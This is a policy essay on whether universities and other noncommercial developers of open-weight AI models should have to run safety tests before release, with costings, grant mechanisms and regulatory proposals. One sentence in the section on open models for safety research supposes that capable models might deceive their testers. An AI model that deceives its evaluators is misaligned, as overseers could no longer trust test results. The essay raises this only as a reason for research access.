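Germany's review of dual-use research is mainly advisory. After the bird flu dispute, the DFG, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, issued joint recommendations. Universities and institutes set up local ethics committees for security-relevant research in any discipline. Researchers with doubts about a project can ask their committee for an opinion, which normally isn't binding. The German constitution protects the freedom of science, which makes compulsory review harder to defend.

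Leopoldina's *The Handling of Security-Relevant Research in Germany* explains that a national Joint Committee helps institutions apply the recommendations and advises the two sponsors. It also warns that failing to publish can also be unethical, for example if it delays a vaccine. The committee's progress report, *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), describes growing pressure on science from national security interests. Leopoldina has since announced that the committee's mandate runs until 2030.

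This approach would be the easier one to extend to AI, because the committees already cover every field and someone can ask about an AI model even if it doesn't fit a legal definition. However, a team that is confident in its model has no reason to ask, and one that gets unfavorable advice can ignore it. A university could still step in later in a biology experiment, but it can't do so once an AI model's weights are public.

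### Where the comparison breaks down

The first American policy on dual-use research covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, so a researcher could check a project against it in minutes. No such list exists for a general language model, since the same weights can write poetry, fix code and answer questions about viruses. The 2026 policy drops the list in biology too, and judges research by what it might lead to, whatever the agent. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns in the 虎嗅网 article that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. A release board that reviewed any model with "dangerous capabilities" would have the same problem. A compute threshold would be clear, and a few published test scores could cover smaller models that turn out to be unusually capable in biology or hacking.

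In virology, the experiment creates the hazard, because nobody can be sure an altered virus spreads until it exists. Review therefore has to come before the work. An AI developer can train a model, keep it on the university's disks and measure what it can do, so a review board can base its release decision on test results instead of forecasts. This is the biggest advantage AI review has over review in biology, and projects like Marin lose it by publishing weights during training.

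A board that reviewed only the finished model would still be too late to ask for filtered training data or for money and computing time to be set aside for tests. It could make both requests in a short review of the plan, much like Stanford's, and then review the finished model before release.

The federal body for biology will draw on specialists in more than a dozen fields, from microbiology to law enforcement. Stanford's panel included professors of history, sociology, medicine and computer science, who were well suited to asking whether an AI tutor would put teachers out of work. Few universities have five people who can tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and the people who can may already work on the project under review. Several universities could share one board, with a public evaluator doing the most sensitive tests.

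**Joint projects.** About ten institutions worked on Apertus. If each had its own board and a copy of the weights, the most lenient board would in effect decide for all of them, because any partner could publish once its own board approved. The 2026 policy allows for lead researchers at several institutions but doesn't specify which institution's committee is in charge. A consortium would have to name one board in its agreement and bind every partner to that board's decision.

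The biology rules apply to researchers and institutions that take federal money. Others are only "strongly encouraged" to follow them, though ignoring them may count against a later funding application. BigScience had no institution of its own, but many of its volunteers worked at universities with review committees. The rules cover some work of this kind, because universities that take federal money must also look for and report dangerous research that someone else funds. The same rule for AI would give a volunteer's employer a reason to ask about the project, but dozens of universities might then review one model, and none would have power over its release. The rule would not cover hobbyists or strangers on a network like the one that trained Covenant-72B.

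### Proposals to extend review to AI

Existing proposals mostly concern grants. In 2024, Stanford HAI asked the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to copy part of Stanford's review. Applicants already describe how their work might benefit society, and under the proposal they would also describe possible harms. An existing panel, joined by one or two extra experts, would judge whether the team could deal with those harms. This would take less time than a separate board but would leave the decision with people who are mainly judging the science. The NSF is now replacing the guide that Stanford HAI wanted to amend, and took comments on a second draft until 27 November.

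*Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* recommends including a specific trustworthiness assessment in every funding call for AI research and development, in response to reports of AI systems that discriminated or didn't work as advertised. Applicants would be responsible for finding the expertise they need. The proposal doesn't give anyone a say in what happens to finished model weights.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, argues in the article on 虎嗅网 that the new biology policy is meant to chill all research into infectious disease. Hers is the sharpest criticism of the rules, and it would also apply to a release board. A university afraid of a five-year funding ban would rather refuse a release than defend one, and students whose model failed an unclear test would have nobody to complain to. Bernstein and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that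 heavy regulation of research produces paperwork and "ethical window dressing" instead of better behaviour. They say one advantage of their own review is that it is free of such rules.

Both objections are stronger against a board that reviews everything. Almost no university trains models near 10^25 FLOP, so a board that looked only at those, and at smaller models with worrying test scores, would meet rarely and leave ordinary AI research alone. Its review would need a time limit, like a hold by a supercomputing centre, because a board with too few experts could otherwise block a release by never reaching a decision.

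## Safety testing as a condition of public funding

The American biology rules apply to universities because the government pays for the research and can stop paying. Public money also pays for many of the largest noncommercial AI models, so a funder could require safety tests before release without a new law. Funders have asked for little safety testing so far. Of the calls and awards described here, only one, an EU call, lists the safety of the finished model as something to measure, and it doesn't name a test.

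### How a grant condition binds

A grant agreement is a contract. The recipient promises to do the work in its proposal, deliver results by certain dates and respect the conditions of the call, and the funder pays in instalments. Under the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the standard agreement for the EU research programme Horizon Europe, a funder that suspects a breach can go through these steps:

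1. **Review.** The funder can examine the project while it runs and for a set time afterwards, with outside experts if it needs them. Recipients must supply the information it asks for and have 30 days to comment on its findings.
2. **Suspension.** It can stop payments on suspicion of a serious breach, after giving the recipient 30 days to reply. Serious breaches include ignoring the call conditions, failing to provide required information and breaking ethics rules.
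3. **Reduction.** It can cut the grant in proportion to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.
4. **Recovery.** It can demand money back, deduct the debt from other EU payments to the same institution, or go to court.
5. **Termination.** It can end the grant, or one partner's part in it.

Repeated or systemic breaches can also cost an institution money under its other EU grants, which matters to a university that holds dozens.

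A testing condition in a grant agreement doesn't depend on whether the law counts the recipient as a provider or a frontier developer. New York's law exempts a local college doing academic research, and the EU's testing duty doesn't apply to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but a university in either position would still be bound by its grant agreement. The funder wouldn't have to show that uploading the weights was a commercial activity. It could also set the condition before training starts, when the team can still plan for it.

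A grant reduction usually comes too late to stop a release, because most models come out near the end of a grant, when the recipient has spent most of the money. The Commission also calculates each partner's reduction on that partner's own share, so a partner with 1% of the budget could leak the weights early and lose no more than that 1% through the reduction.

### What funders of open models ask for now

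NSF and NVIDIA are paying for Ai2's open models for science. According to the award's public abstract, reproduced in the government contracts database HigherGov, the models will stay up to date with new scientific papers. The abstract emphasizes "open and evolving evaluations" but does not mention safety testing or misuse. Neither does NSF's announcement, which lists better prediction of protein function among the first uses.

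The detailed terms of the agreement could contain more than the abstract does. The award is a cooperative agreement, a type of federal grant in which the agency stays involved in the work, so NSF could ask for a testing milestone as the project goes on. It would have some leverage, because it had committed $18.1 million of the estimated $75 million total listed in NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*. The other $57 million or so depends on later decisions in an award that runs to July 2030.

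OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres building open models for more than 30 languages. *OpenEuroLLM* (Hajič, 2025), written by the project's coordinator, places it in a set of 2024 calls under Digital Europe, an EU programme for putting digital technology into use. One €25 million topic in those calls closely matches the project. Under that topic, the European Commission sought an open-source European foundation model. Its call document, *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), listed "Validation of the safety of the deployable model, through appropriate testing procedures" among the measures of success. It didn't specify which procedures would be appropriate or what would happen if a model failed.

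OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists safety among the things to evaluate, and a slide from an OpenEuroLLM presentation includes the line "Models released based on evaluation results". But the project's public schedule, *OELLM's Deliverables*, has no separate item for safety tests. The final evaluation report, which will cover multilingual and regulatory aspects, and the final models are both due on 31 January 2028. A funder that received them together would have no time to act on bad results.

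This project could also come close to the EU threshold. According to AI Sweden, one of the partners, the project received 10 million GPU-hours on European supercomputers in December 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for a well-run H100, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the team spent every hour on one model. The team plans several models, so the figure for each should be lower.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, an EU competition, offered one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes the prize without mentioning safety tests. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* adds that the model must comply fully with the AI Act and have open weights. Complying with the Act would require testing only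 above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so the competition's rule adds no testing obligation of its own. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won, as heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reported.

The Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus, also awards grants, mainly of computing time. It says projects in its 2026 call could request more than 500,000 GPU-hours and, in exceptional cases, up to 200,000 francs in cash. The criteria in its *Large Grants* include ethical use, regulatory compliance and open weights, and they mention safety as a research subject. But a proposal has to match only "several" criteria, so a team could qualify on scientific merit and openness alone. The Apertus 1.5 team still tested its model thoroughly, but other teams might not.

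**BharatGen**, based at IIT Bombay, has the most computing power of these projects. It won 9.88 billion rupees ($112 million) from the Indian government, including the use of 13,642 NVIDIA GPUs for a year, according to *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support*. If all of them matched the H100 speed assumed above and worked on one model without a break, they would perform about

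13,642 × 8,760 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.5 × 10^14) ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

which is above even the American threshold. BharatGen plans a family of models of up to a trillion parameters, and no real run is that efficient, but an EU-threshold run would need only about a fifteenth of this.

The Indian programme judges proposals on innovation, technical approach, track record and milestones, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*. None of these criteria covers safety. DST's *Launch of BharatGen*, a statement from India's science ministry, lists four distinguishing features of the project, including its open-source platform but not safety testing. The programme already ties payments to milestones, so adding a test report would be a small change.

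**Philanthropy.** Ai2 long relied on the estate of its founder, Paul Allen, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF*. The Huangs' foundation donated the computers for Marin's largest run. Private foundations don't have to publish their grant agreements, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a gift comes with safety terms. Foundations are also freer than public agencies to add such terms, because appropriations law doesn't bind them and they can change their terms for the next grant.

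### Horizon Europe already asks about misuse

A testing condition could build on the reviews already used in EU research funding. The European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025) describes two, one for ethics and one for security.

The ethics review starts with a self-assessment. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) asks whether an AI system could harm society through its intended use or "plausible alternative uses". Applicants who answer yes must describe the risks and how they will address them during development and deployment and afterwards. Ethics experts then screen the proposal and examine serious or complex cases more closely. They can check the project again while it runs.

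For security, applicants state in a table whether, among other things, the work could help criminals or lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff can refer a proposal for further review even if the applicant answered no to every question. National security experts then review the worrying cases and can require the team to restrict certain results, set up a security advisory board or narrow the work. They can also refuse funding. Their requirements become part of the grant agreement, and the European Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021) warns that breaking them can lead to a reduced or terminated grant.

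The Commission can therefore already make a team hold back part of its results, but its review doesn't include testing the model. The experts judge a proposal written before the model exists, and the security review concentrates on protecting sensitive information. This approach suits a study of weaknesses in airport security, one of the Commission's own examples, better than a language model. The simplest change would be to add the second review suggested above for university boards, with the same experts looking at the test results before release.

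### What a workable condition would contain

No funder is known to use the following terms.

| Element | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition applies if a model's total training compute will exceed 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or if it beats every model already available for download on the funder's chosen biology or hacking tests |
| Responsible person | A named employee of the institution that will publish the model controls the release account and signs the test report |
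| Budget | The project reserves 2% of its cash and 2% of its computing time for testing and can't spend them on anything else |
| Evaluator | An outside body with no stake in the project repeats the main tests; the recipient names it before training starts and pays it whatever the result |
| Release rule | The team may publish if a copy with its refusals removed and further harmful training stays below a limit fixed in the agreement; otherwise the funder has 30 days to decide, with one extension to 90 |
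| Publication | Scores and methods come out with the model, or without it if the team withholds the weights; details that would help an attacker go only to the funder |

The compute trigger is half the EU threshold and would have covered Apertus but not Ai2's published models or Marin's. Like a supercomputing centre's check, it has to count compute from every source, including what was used to train the starting model. The capability trigger would cover a smaller model with unusual skills, and the public tests it needs cost little to run.

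A fixed limit is better than a comparison with the best open model of the day, because that standard would rise with each release. The funder's deadline is harder to get right. If the funder misses it, the team should be free to publish, as with a hold by a supercomputing centre. A slow funder could therefore allow the release of a dangerous model, so it would need to have its advisers ready before the results arrive.

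The test report should be a separate deliverable, due before the weights, and the funder should withhold the last instalment until the report arrives. For OpenEuroLLM, this would mean making the evaluation report due earlier, for example in October 2027, and keeping the due date for the final models.

### Costing it on OpenEuroLLM

ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* puts the project's funding at €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from Digital Europe. At 2%, the cash reserve would be €748,000. The amounts below are illustrative, not quotations.

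| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two evaluation specialists for 18 months, at €100,000 a year each | €300,000 |
| Outside biology and hacking evaluators | €250,000 |
| Manual testing in the project's languages | €100,000 |
| Repeat tests after changes to the model | €98,000 |
| Total | €748,000 |

This would pay for a competent evaluation with existing test material, but not for many new tests.

Two per cent of the computing time is 200,000 GPU-hours. A simple fine-tuning attack on a 70-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred, so the team could run hundreds of them. But an effort like Prime Intellect's, at about 740,000 hours, would need nearly four times the reserve. The tests would therefore show what an ordinary attacker could do with the model but leave more doubt about a well-funded one. To cover well-funded attackers as well, a funder would need to reserve 7% to 8% of the hours.

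Digital Europe pays about 55% of this budget. If it funded testing at the same rate, the partners would have to pay about €336,000 themselves, and universities might see the condition as a tax on open models. The Commission could instead cover the full cost of testing, as it did for all costs under another topic in the same set of calls, which funded the coordination of language technology projects.

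Setting aside a percentage for testing works badly for small awards. *UNH Researcher Joins $152M Project to Advance AI for Scientific Research* (Potier, 2025) reports that the University of New Hampshire received just over $500,000 under Ai2's project. Two percent of that is about $10,000, and 2% of the largest cash award in the Swiss call is 4,000 francs. In these cases the lead institution or the funder should do the testing for everyone. The Swiss AI Initiative already shares 48 months of engineers' time among its funded projects, and it could also share evaluators. The evaluators would have to come from outside the initiative, because it both awards the grants and develops Apertus.

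### Do researchers keep such promises?

Funders have long required grant holders to make their papers free to read, but compliance varies widely by funder. Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?*, examined more than a million papers covered by the rules of 12 funders and found that about two thirds were free to read. The share was around 90% for the NIH and Britain's Wellcome Trust, but 23% for Canada's social science funder. From 2013, the NIH delayed the next year's money for projects whose papers didn't comply. Enforcement doesn't explain the whole gap, because medical researchers also had a well-established public archive for their papers.

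Promises to share on request are much less reliable. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested data from the researchers behind nearly 1,800 papers that had offered to share it, and only about 7% did so. Those promises were made to journals, not funders, but the low rate is a good reason to require teams to publish test results instead of offering them on request.

An NIH-style penalty can still fix a missed open-access deadline, because a paper can go online a year late with little harm. But a missing safety test can't be put right once the weights are out, so payment has to depend on the test being done before release, which is a stricter rule than any of these mandates used.

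### Objections

The most serious practical objection is that funders want open models quickly. The announcement of the Ai2 award quotes a White House official on the need for America to lead in open models, and a team that delivered late might reasonably fear for its next grant. The agreement should therefore treat a delay for testing as an approved extension, and count a withheld model with a published test report as a completed deliverable. Funders can also support open models while limiting their release. Under the Digital Europe call, all parts of the model were to be available, but for security reasons a European body was to license them to European actors that met certain conditions. That restriction concerned foreign control rather than dangerous abilities, but it shows that the Commission will limit access to an open model when it sees a reason.

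Projects also have multiple funders. Ai2 has support from NSF, NVIDIA and the Allen estate, and OpenEuroLLM gets its funding and computing time from different EU bodies. If each funder looked only at its own grant, none might notice that together they were supporting a frontier-scale run. Recipients should have to declare all their support, and the funders should choose one funder to receive the test report, so that the team doesn't have to run separate tests for each.

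Donated computing is a bigger gap. NVIDIA's $77 million for Ai2 comes as "technology, resources, and expertise", according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*. NSF could still cover models trained on those chips if its condition applied to everything the project produced, not only to what NSF's money bought. The condition would not apply to a model trained entirely with private gifts. Donors would have to adopt the same terms voluntarily, which a chip company may be reluctant to do because it benefits when more people train large models.

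Funders in one country could also weaken testing conditions set in another. Project Tapestry has partners in several countries, and the AI Alliance announced in June that BharatGen would anchor India's part. If a European funder required partners to hold the base model until it was tested and the Indian government didn't, BharatGen could publish its copy while the European partners were still waiting for the tests. The European funder can't bind BharatGen, but it can forbid its own grant holders to send weights to any partner that hasn't accepted the same hold. That would protect the release but make the joint training somewhat harder, because it depends on exchanging weights.

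## Should noncommercial developers be exempt?

A grant condition binds only the projects that take the grant. Legislators have to decide whether the law should require other noncommercial developers to test at all. Few people have explicitly asked for a noncommercial exemption in public. But trade groups have criticized duties on open models in general, and the largest AI companies propose thresholds that would exclude most universities and startups.

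Three claims, each partly true, support an exemption: testing costs weigh most on developers without revenue, independent safety research needs open academic models, and an academic release adds little risk when stronger models are already free to download. Together, they better support funding the tests or exempting weak models than exempting developers because they are noncommercial.

### Testing without revenue

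The evaluation costed above for OpenEuroLLM came to €748,000, which is under 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the state laws' $500 million threshold. BigScience couldn't have paid any of it. Legal requirements would also burden developers unevenly. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

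One objection to an exemption is that nobody trains a frontier-scale model on a small budget. The computing would cost tens of millions of dollars on a commercial cloud, and testing would add only 2% to 5% to that cost. But universities rarely raise that money. They get computing time on public machines instead, which they can't use to pay a virologist for testing.

The burden is therefore real, but it comes from lacking the money for one known expense, the test. A government could fund the test instead of exempting these developers from it.

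### Safety research on open models

Some safety experiments need a model whose training data outsiders can see. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute could measure the effect of filtering out biology texts only because they knew every document in their models' training data. Academic and nonprofit projects publish the most training data. In Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, which scores releases from 0 to 100, two Olmo models from Ai2 and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus share the top score of 89, while OpenAI's o3 scores 6. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for "truly open source" models for science and society.

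However, this research has mostly used small models. A duty that starts at the EU threshold would not have applied to the filtering experiment, Olmo or Apertus. Researchers can fairly answer that they will eventually need much more capable open models, because some behaviour, such as deceiving testers, may appear only in those. But a test would normally delay the release of such a model by only weeks, and if the model failed, researchers could still study it on the university's servers.

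Companies can also be open about their models. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models an openness score of 67 because NVIDIA published detailed reports, tools and datasets. An exemption meant to reward research value would have to depend on what a developer publishes rather than on whether it makes a profit.

### The marginal-risk argument

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other sources. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in hacking, at six to seven months in October according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for earlier open models.

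Academic models are further behind. Feuer estimates that Marin's Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the leading open models of similar size, which are not the strongest open models. The typical academic model is therefore probably more than a year behind the closed frontier. On these figures, an attacker would have no reason to choose it over a free model from a company.

The argument would justify exempting any weak model, though, including a startup's. It also depends on a lag that could close without more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10^24 to train V3.2. Apertus used 6.7 × 10^24, more than either. The lag comes mostly from data and method, so a university team that caught up on those could match a leading open model and stay under every legal threshold.

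A model's average score can also hide one test on which it does much better or worse, a researcher at Ai2 warns in the newsletter Interconnects. The same researcher doubts that open models are as close to the frontier as a popular index suggests. For safety, the concern is that a model could trail overall but lead in biology. This would be least surprising in models aimed at science, which Ai2's NSF award funds.

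Universities also tend to publish their data and training code, which let others rebuild the model with changes. The data and code still add something when a company has released a stronger model but shared only its weights.

A few public tests, run on a copy of the model with its refusals removed, would show whether it really is behind others, as defenders of the exemption can reply. But a developer who runs them has tested the model, so the marginal-risk argument can't be a reason to skip the tests that support it.

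### Capability, recall and the university route

The basic argument against an exemption is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, whoever releases it. Weights that help someone make a weapon are just as dangerous when a university posts them. Anthropic took this position in late July 2026, when it called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It said that it had never wanted a ban on open weights and that testing would have to be global to work.

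Supporters of open models answer that defenders need them as much as attackers do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks the supporters' argument is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Anthropic gives the example of biology, where an attacker might soon work quickly with common materials while a vaccine takes years. The argument that open models help defenders is stronger for software, which its makers can patch, than for disease.

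Nobody can recall published weights, as even the companies that campaign for open models concede. This is a reason to test any open model before release, whether it comes from Meta or EPFL. But a company can choose to keep its weights private, while most noncommercial projects exist to publish theirs. An exemption for noncommercial developers would therefore cover a group that can almost never withdraw a flawed model.

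A company could also release a model through an exempt university by supplying the chips and engineers, letting the university post the weights, and then building products on them like anyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a similar tactic, in which a developer splits its spending among several companies. They point out that courts and regulators already look through such structures, for example with common-control tests in banking. That approach works for subsidiaries but not for this arrangement, because a sponsor doesn't control a university. New York's 2025 bill included a rule against part of this problem, but the 2026 rewrite dropped it.

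Companies and universities already develop some models jointly. Epoch AI lists GLM-4.6 under both Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and later GLM models under Zhipu AI alone. There is no sign that anyone was avoiding a rule, but a law that exempted universities would have to specify whether joint models like GLM-4.6 qualified.

### The campaign against New York's bill

The AI Alliance (2025), the coalition behind Project Tapestry, wrote to New York's legislative leaders about the RAISE Act on 10 June 2025. It said it represented the open-source community, including "academic experts, and nonprofits". It argued that the developer of an open model can't foresee or control what other people do with it, so holding developers responsible for misuse would effectively ban large open models in the state. It also called training compute a bad proxy for risk, since small, efficient models already compete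 with the largest.

Advertisements warning about jobs followed on 23 November. Field (2025) reported in The Verge, in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, that the Alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on them and may have reached more than two million people. Field named nine universities and colleges among the Alliance's members, including New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern, and asked whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern responded, and it did not comment before publication.

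Membership is thus the only evidence in Field's report that these universities shared the Alliance's view. The universities also had little to fear for their own models, because the bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges doing academic research. But they had an indirect interest in the bill, because companies that withheld open models from New York would have withheld them from its universities too.

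Business groups made similar objections. Trade associations criticized pre-deployment duties in R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025). CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, argued that liability for other people's actions threatened open-source development in particular. Hedger's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), written for the trade association NetChoice, asked the governor to veto the bill. Venture investors complained in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* that the bill would disproportionately harm open source.

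More than 150 parents asked the governor to sign the bill unchanged. The version she signed left out a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. For open developers, this was the most important change, because the ban could have stopped a release outright. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that had backed the bill, still celebrated a victory over "big-money opposition".

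### The 2026 letter on open weights

The dispute became national in July 2026, when reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including EleutherAI, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Open Athena, which runs Marin. Neither Ai2 nor any university is on the list.

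The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions". They want the government to give researchers more computing power and to invest in shared evaluation tools. They don't say whether a test before release would count as a premature restriction. Signing doesn't imply opposition to testing, since leaders at both Google and OpenAI have called for tests.

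The Open Forum for AI, a group of academics and nonprofits led by Carnegie Mellon, called in September for more American open models. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs the call, citing competition, local control and lower costs, but doesn't mention testing. According to All Things Open, the initiative's main complaint about state laws is that they don't separate developers from deployers, so contributors to open projects could be liable for uses they don't control.

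### Regulating companies or regulating models

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on the developer as an organisation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative.

They reject triggers based on the model for several reasons. Training compute predicts ability less well than it did, because companies now also improve models through reinforcement learning and by letting them compute for longer on each question. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute is also awkward to count when a run fails and restarts, or when a model keeps learning after release. A trigger based on dangerous abilities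 would reward developers for not looking for them. Some risks, such as sabotage by an employee, don't depend on a model's properties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) makes a related argument against targeting individual models, because today's systems combine several models with other software and computing power.

A spending trigger would exempt every noncommercial project described here without mentioning universities, since even the Ai2 and BharatGen awards are far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that regulating the largest firms would not be enough if models well behind the frontier became able to help many people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer for that case.

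Part of that scenario has happened in hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the leading open model in its hacking tests, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

Their own comparison of banks and drugs also fits open weights badly. They say it makes sense to regulate a bank as a firm, because its conduct can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and to regulate drugs one by one, because a shipped drug rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does. A downloaded model is much more like the drug. Once the weights are out, the developer's governance and security no longer affect them, so the time to check them is before release.

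### What the proposals would mean for a university

Anthropic (2026) proposed a hybrid in June, a month before it called for testing all sufficiently capable models. Its framework covers developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A university would normally fall outside it, however dangerous its model, since tuition and hospital fees aren't AI revenue. The framework suggests adding a capability threshold later, which would bring it closer to Anthropic's July position.

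Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a standards body define frontier models by their benchmark results. He would apply this to open and closed models alike and exempt "non-frontier models", including those from academia. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) calls in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory, capability-based rules that apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to researchers far from the frontier.

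| Proposal or law | What triggers the duties | University model behind the frontier | University model at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Covered above 10^25 FLOP | Covered above 10^25 FLOP or if designated |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 10^25 FLOP plus AI revenue or research spending | Exempt | Exempt |
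| Anthropic, July 2026 | Sufficient capability | Depends on where the line is | Covered |
| Hassabis | Benchmark results | Exempt | Covered |
| Lehane | Capability, at well-resourced laboratories | Exempt if far behind | Unclear |

A duty triggered by tested capability treats every developer alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection about developers not looking for dangerous capabilities is much weaker if an outside body runs the qualifying tests, or if every developer above a modest size must run a few low-cost public ones. Hassabis's version has a different weakness. His standards body would keep raising the benchmark threshold as AI improves, but the level at which a model can help build a weapon stays the same. A university model could therefore be dangerous and still too far behind the frontier to need a test. A threshold fixed at the level of danger avoids this problem.

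**Public funding** would let the testing requirement still apply to noncommercial developers without making them pay for it. Anthropic's framework suggests using government money or a common industry fund to keep evaluators independent of the developers they assess. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for his proposed standards body. According to Fortune (2026), its board would include independent experts and members of the open-source community. CAISI, the American public evaluator, has already assessed GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though well behind the strongest closed American models.

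Noncommercial developers could have lighter duties, modeled on the EU's steward status for open-source software, under which regulators can issue orders but not fines. Anthropic's framework would require risk reports every six months, yearly certification and a continuing security programme. These duties make sense for a company that keeps running its models, but very little for a consortium that publishes one set of weights and disbands. The requirements worth keeping are testing before release and publishing the results. California's lower tier instead requires a basic transparency page and no test.

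### A university model that matches the best open one

Suppose a university consortium uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that matches GLM-5.3 on general benchmarks. That much compute is plausible given Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It is also below the EU threshold, so the consortium would currently have no testing duty unless the Commission designated the model.

With a full exemption, nobody pays for tests and the head of the project decides when to publish. This may well do no harm, since attackers already have GLM-5.3, and it saves the university some €750,000. But equal benchmark scores don't show equal ability in biology, and a consortium that trained on more scientific papers might have produced the strongest open model in that field without knowing it. A public evaluator could find out after the release, as CAISI can with any downloadable model, but nobody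 could then withdraw the weights. The next sponsor looking for a way around the rules would also know that it could avoid them by releasing through a university.

Under a full testing duty, the university pays for the tests and judges its own results, but a regulator can overrule it. The university has computing hours but no budget for biologists, so it would probably run the public test suites, write up the results and hope the regulator accepts them, or it might spend months looking for money. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and a stronger successor was out by October, so a model delayed by four months might no longer match the best. Some teams would train a smaller model instead, or give the release to a company that could afford the tests but might not publish the data and code.

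Under a funded duty, a public body pays an evaluator of its choice, and the university supplies the computing time. At the OpenEuroLLM price, ten such tests a year would cost about €7.5 million. If a levy on AI companies paid for them, the total cost would be under 2% of the revenue of a single company at the $500 million revenue threshold. The university publishes if the altered model stays below a limit fixed in advance. Otherwise the public body decides within a deadline, perhaps the 30 days that Hassabis proposes for reviews.

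The hardest case is a university model that exceeds the limit in hacking but is no better at it than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Blocking it would keep a well-documented model from researchers while attackers used GLM-5.3. Allowing it would bring back the shifting comparison with other models that the fixed limit was meant to replace. The public body could allow the release only if tests of both models, with their refusals removed, showed that the university's model was no more capable in any dangerous field, and it could publish its reasons. It would need to fine-tune GLM-5.3 as thoroughly as the university's model, which would add to the cost.

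Funding the tests creates problems. Noncommercial developers' tests could wait behind those for larger companies, and a government could cut the money or silence the evaluator, as the pause in CAISI's public reports suggests. If industry paid, companies that sell closed models would be funding the evaluators of their free competitors, and a few board seats for open-source developers might not be enough protection. A company might also send its model through a university to get free tests. The public would then pay for tests the company could afford, but the model would still be tested before its release.
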